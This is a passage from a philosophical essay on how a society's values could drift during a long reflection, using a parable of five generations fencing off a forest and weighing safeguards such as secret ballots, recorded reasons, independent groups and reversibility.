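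A more modest version of Hanson's view treats survival as evidence. He describes each human goal as something a culture once bet would help it adapt. If a goal has helped for a long time, there may be a good reason for it, as there is for the fear of snakes. But survival is evidence only about what affects survival. Centuries of war would have favoured peoples who were ready to fight and obey, but that doesn't show that their enemies deserved to die.

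It matters very little to a group choosing how many children to have that Hanson's reasons are of the wrong kind, but it matters a great deal to people in a long reflection who want to know what would be best. If they adopted values because those values last, all their descendants might eventually agree, but the agreement would show only that they had faced the same competition.

### Five generations at the fence

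Values can also go wrong over a long period even when nobody is competing and everyone reasons well. Suppose the society gives up the songs and keeps only the reverence that holds up under inspection. The lichens are real, and everybody has seen them.

1. The first generation finds that the lichens die wherever people trim the branches, and comes to value leaving the trees alone.
2. Their children find that walkers' boots kill the seedlings. They close the paths and learn to love the forest from its edge.
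3. The next generation notices from the edge something that earlier people had missed, which is that the forest gets on perfectly well without them. They come to care about its wildness more than about any species in it.
4. Their children ask whether surveys are compatible with wildness. The botanists cut samples, hammer in markers and frighten the birds, and the harm is real. The society ends the surveys and puts up a fence.
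5. The fifth generation reveres a wild place that nobody has entered for forty years. A disease has killed the lichens and most of the oaks, and nobody knows.

Each of the first four changes meets the conditions for learning. People could have been wrong about the boots, and would have kept the paths open if the seedlings had survived. Nobody got a reward for the new value, so switching the reward would have changed nothing. Yet by the end the society would revere the forest just the same whatever was behind the fence. The problem is the order of the changes. Closing the paths and ending the surveys were reasonable given what people knew, but doing so left them unable to check whether the earlier lessons still held.

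Small errors can add up. If each generation makes one change and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it right, the chance that twenty generations in a row all get it right is about 36 per cent (0.95^20). Later generations can repair some of the mistakes, but only if they go back and check. Errors may partly cancel out if they lean in different directions, but not if they all lean towards what is convenient.

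Copying adds further errors. Hanson points out in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people often learn values by inferring them from what others do, and each person infers something slightly different. These differences may cancel when many people learn from varied examples, but cultures often pass on their values through a few famous songs, films and events. A child in the fifth generation who has seen only the fence might conclude that the forest is holy, dangerous or privately owned.

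The first generation would be horrified by the fifth, but that does not prove the fifth wrong. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson remarks that by the time people are old, they find that the culture has changed, apparently even in its deepest values, and every generation of old people may have felt this about some change that was an improvement. One of Dai's readers suggested limiting future changes by what people valued in 2026, reasoning that if nearly everyone came to hold values that people of 2026 would hate, some totalising set of ideas had probably taken over. He admitted that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands.

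We can compare these cases better by asking whether the change left people more able to discover that it was a mistake. When wives no longer had to obey, men heard more of what women thought, and anyone who believed that women were happier under the old rule could ask them. After the fence went up, the society could find out less about the forest. This test can reveal a problem even when every step looks sound, but it doesn't settle whether a change was for the better, since people can become better informed about the wrong things.

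### The harm of blocking change

Nora Ammann, who distinguished Daniel's way of coming to love jazz from Elsa's, argues that preventing a legitimate change of values is also a harm. If she is right, the fence is not a reason to change as little as possible. She says a society that stopped people from trying to acquire new values would be authoritarian and would deny them a say in the shape of their own lives. Following Kant, she argues that if I want to be able to change my own values, I should want the same for you. Following Rawls, she argues that people designing a society without knowing their place in it would protect everyone's freedom to change. Her argument from Mill is that because we have so often been wrong about what matters, we should leave ourselves room to find out that we are wrong now.

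Mill's point bears most directly on a long reflection, because it applies even to people who are content with their values. The joiner who loves making furniture from oak does not miss winter walks. If the society had forbidden them, he would have lost the chance to discover something and would never have complained.

Ammann also argues that a society can block change without forbidding anything, through something like the value capture that happened to the walker with her booklet. Schools that rank pupils by their grades may gradually lose the ability to recognise curiosity. On her account, people never get a value exactly right at first, so they need to notice their mistakes, and a precise measure makes this harder. She adds that measures are often worth having because they let us compare things across very different settings.

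Critics say that a long reflection would block change on a vast scale. In *long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson observes that many small, harmless choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take something much closer to a world government than preventing nuclear war does. He also expects that people would get used to a static world of discussion, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker made a similar complaint in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), asking why people who could spend ten thousand years on philosophy together would ever want to stop.

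Ord says that he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or settling the galaxy, until people are confident that the risk is low or unavoidable. He calls the idea that he would ban all new technology until the reflection ends a straw man. This answers the charge that nothing could change. But values could still drift in the way that worries Hanson, because ordinary changes in work, family life and entertainment would continue, and together they might shape the final answer more than the philosophers did.

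Stagnation could also make people worse at reflecting. Engineers, farmers and merchants soon find out when they are wrong, so a society full of them has many people used to changing their minds. If the economy also stopped growing, families could get richer only at each other's expense, and a good argument that their own group deserved more would be worth a lot of money. The long reflection would then reward moral conviction more than ordinary life does. This is speculative, and the reverse is possible, since secure people may have less need to deceive themselves. The outcome probably depends on whether people still have practical work at which they can fail.

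### Four safeguards

One safeguard is to remove rewards for conviction. The society could pay the forest's keeper for careful work whatever she concludes, fill the seats of honour by lot, and hold secret ballots on questions of value. This would help the botanist who stopped looking at her trees, and it would weaken the ambitious villager's reason for reverence. It would help the lonely clerk less, because no rule can stop people from preferring the company of those who agree with them. It would do nothing about the singers who outnumber the lookers, or about the fence, since neither depended on a reward. It might also leave fewer people willing to inquire if it removed the honour of finding mistakes along with the honour of being devout.

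The society could also record its reasons. Whenever people changed a value, they would write down what they had found, what they had hoped to find, and what would have changed their minds. The fifth generation could then read that their great-grandparents had closed the paths to protect the seedlings, and check how the seedlings were doing. The record would be much less use against motives that nobody noticed. The clerk would write about lichens without noticing any other motive, and a whole village could make the same mistake. Ammann's point about measures applies here too, because requiring written grounds for every change would favour values that are easy to defend on paper. A woman who had learned to hear something in the silence of the forest might be unable to write down what she had found.

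Groups that reflect independently can find mistakes that none would find alone. After meeting one citizen whom the survey had convinced, the foreign visitor put the chance that the forest merited reverence at about 63 per cent. If she then met someone from another country who was convinced by a separate, equally reliable survey, she should raise her estimate to about 87 per cent. If that person had only read the first survey, her estimate should stay at 63 per cent.

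This works only so far as the groups are independent. They would all contain people who want status and company, and they might all consult the same AI adviser, so they could agree because they shared a fault. The groups would also compete. One that doubled every twenty years would grow more than a thousandfold in two centuries, and a later count of opinions would mostly reflect that growth. Hanson thinks that dividing the world into many small, insular groups would help cultures adapt, but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. Isolation also prevents groups from correcting each other. It may be best to keep them apart until each has reported its conclusions.

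MacAskill proposes in *What We Owe the Future* that people should be fairly free to move between societies, because a society that attracts migrants is probably better in some way. Migration is useful evidence about where life is pleasant. But a family that moves to the reverent valley because it has fewer feuds goes there for the widow's first reason, and its move is no more evidence about the forest than hers was.

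Reversibility is the safeguard closest to Ord's proposal. A reader of Dai's post thought it might be almost enough, arguing that people learn by trial and error and will keep correcting themselves as long as their mistakes are small and slow enough to survive. But a step that is easy to undo can still be permanent if the people who could undo it no longer want to. The society could easily take down its fence, but by the fifth generation nearly everyone would consider that a desecration.

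In a comment on *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, one reader hoped for an assistant cleverer than we are that would give good advice on reflection, keep our original values in control and let us reverse any change. He noted that refusing to change doesn't solve the problem, because people who never change lose influence to those who do. Such an assistant might see that the fence was a mistake. But people would have to be able to tell a trustworthy assistant from a merely persuasive one, and keeping the original values in control would have stopped the first generation's descendants from learning anything that did not count as an improvement by those values.

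The society could use a cruder method and require every generation to send a few people, chosen by lot, through the gate, whether or not anybody wanted to know what was there. The visitors would kill some seedlings. They would find the dead oaks, but those who had grown up loving wildness above everything might report that the forest had never been wilder.
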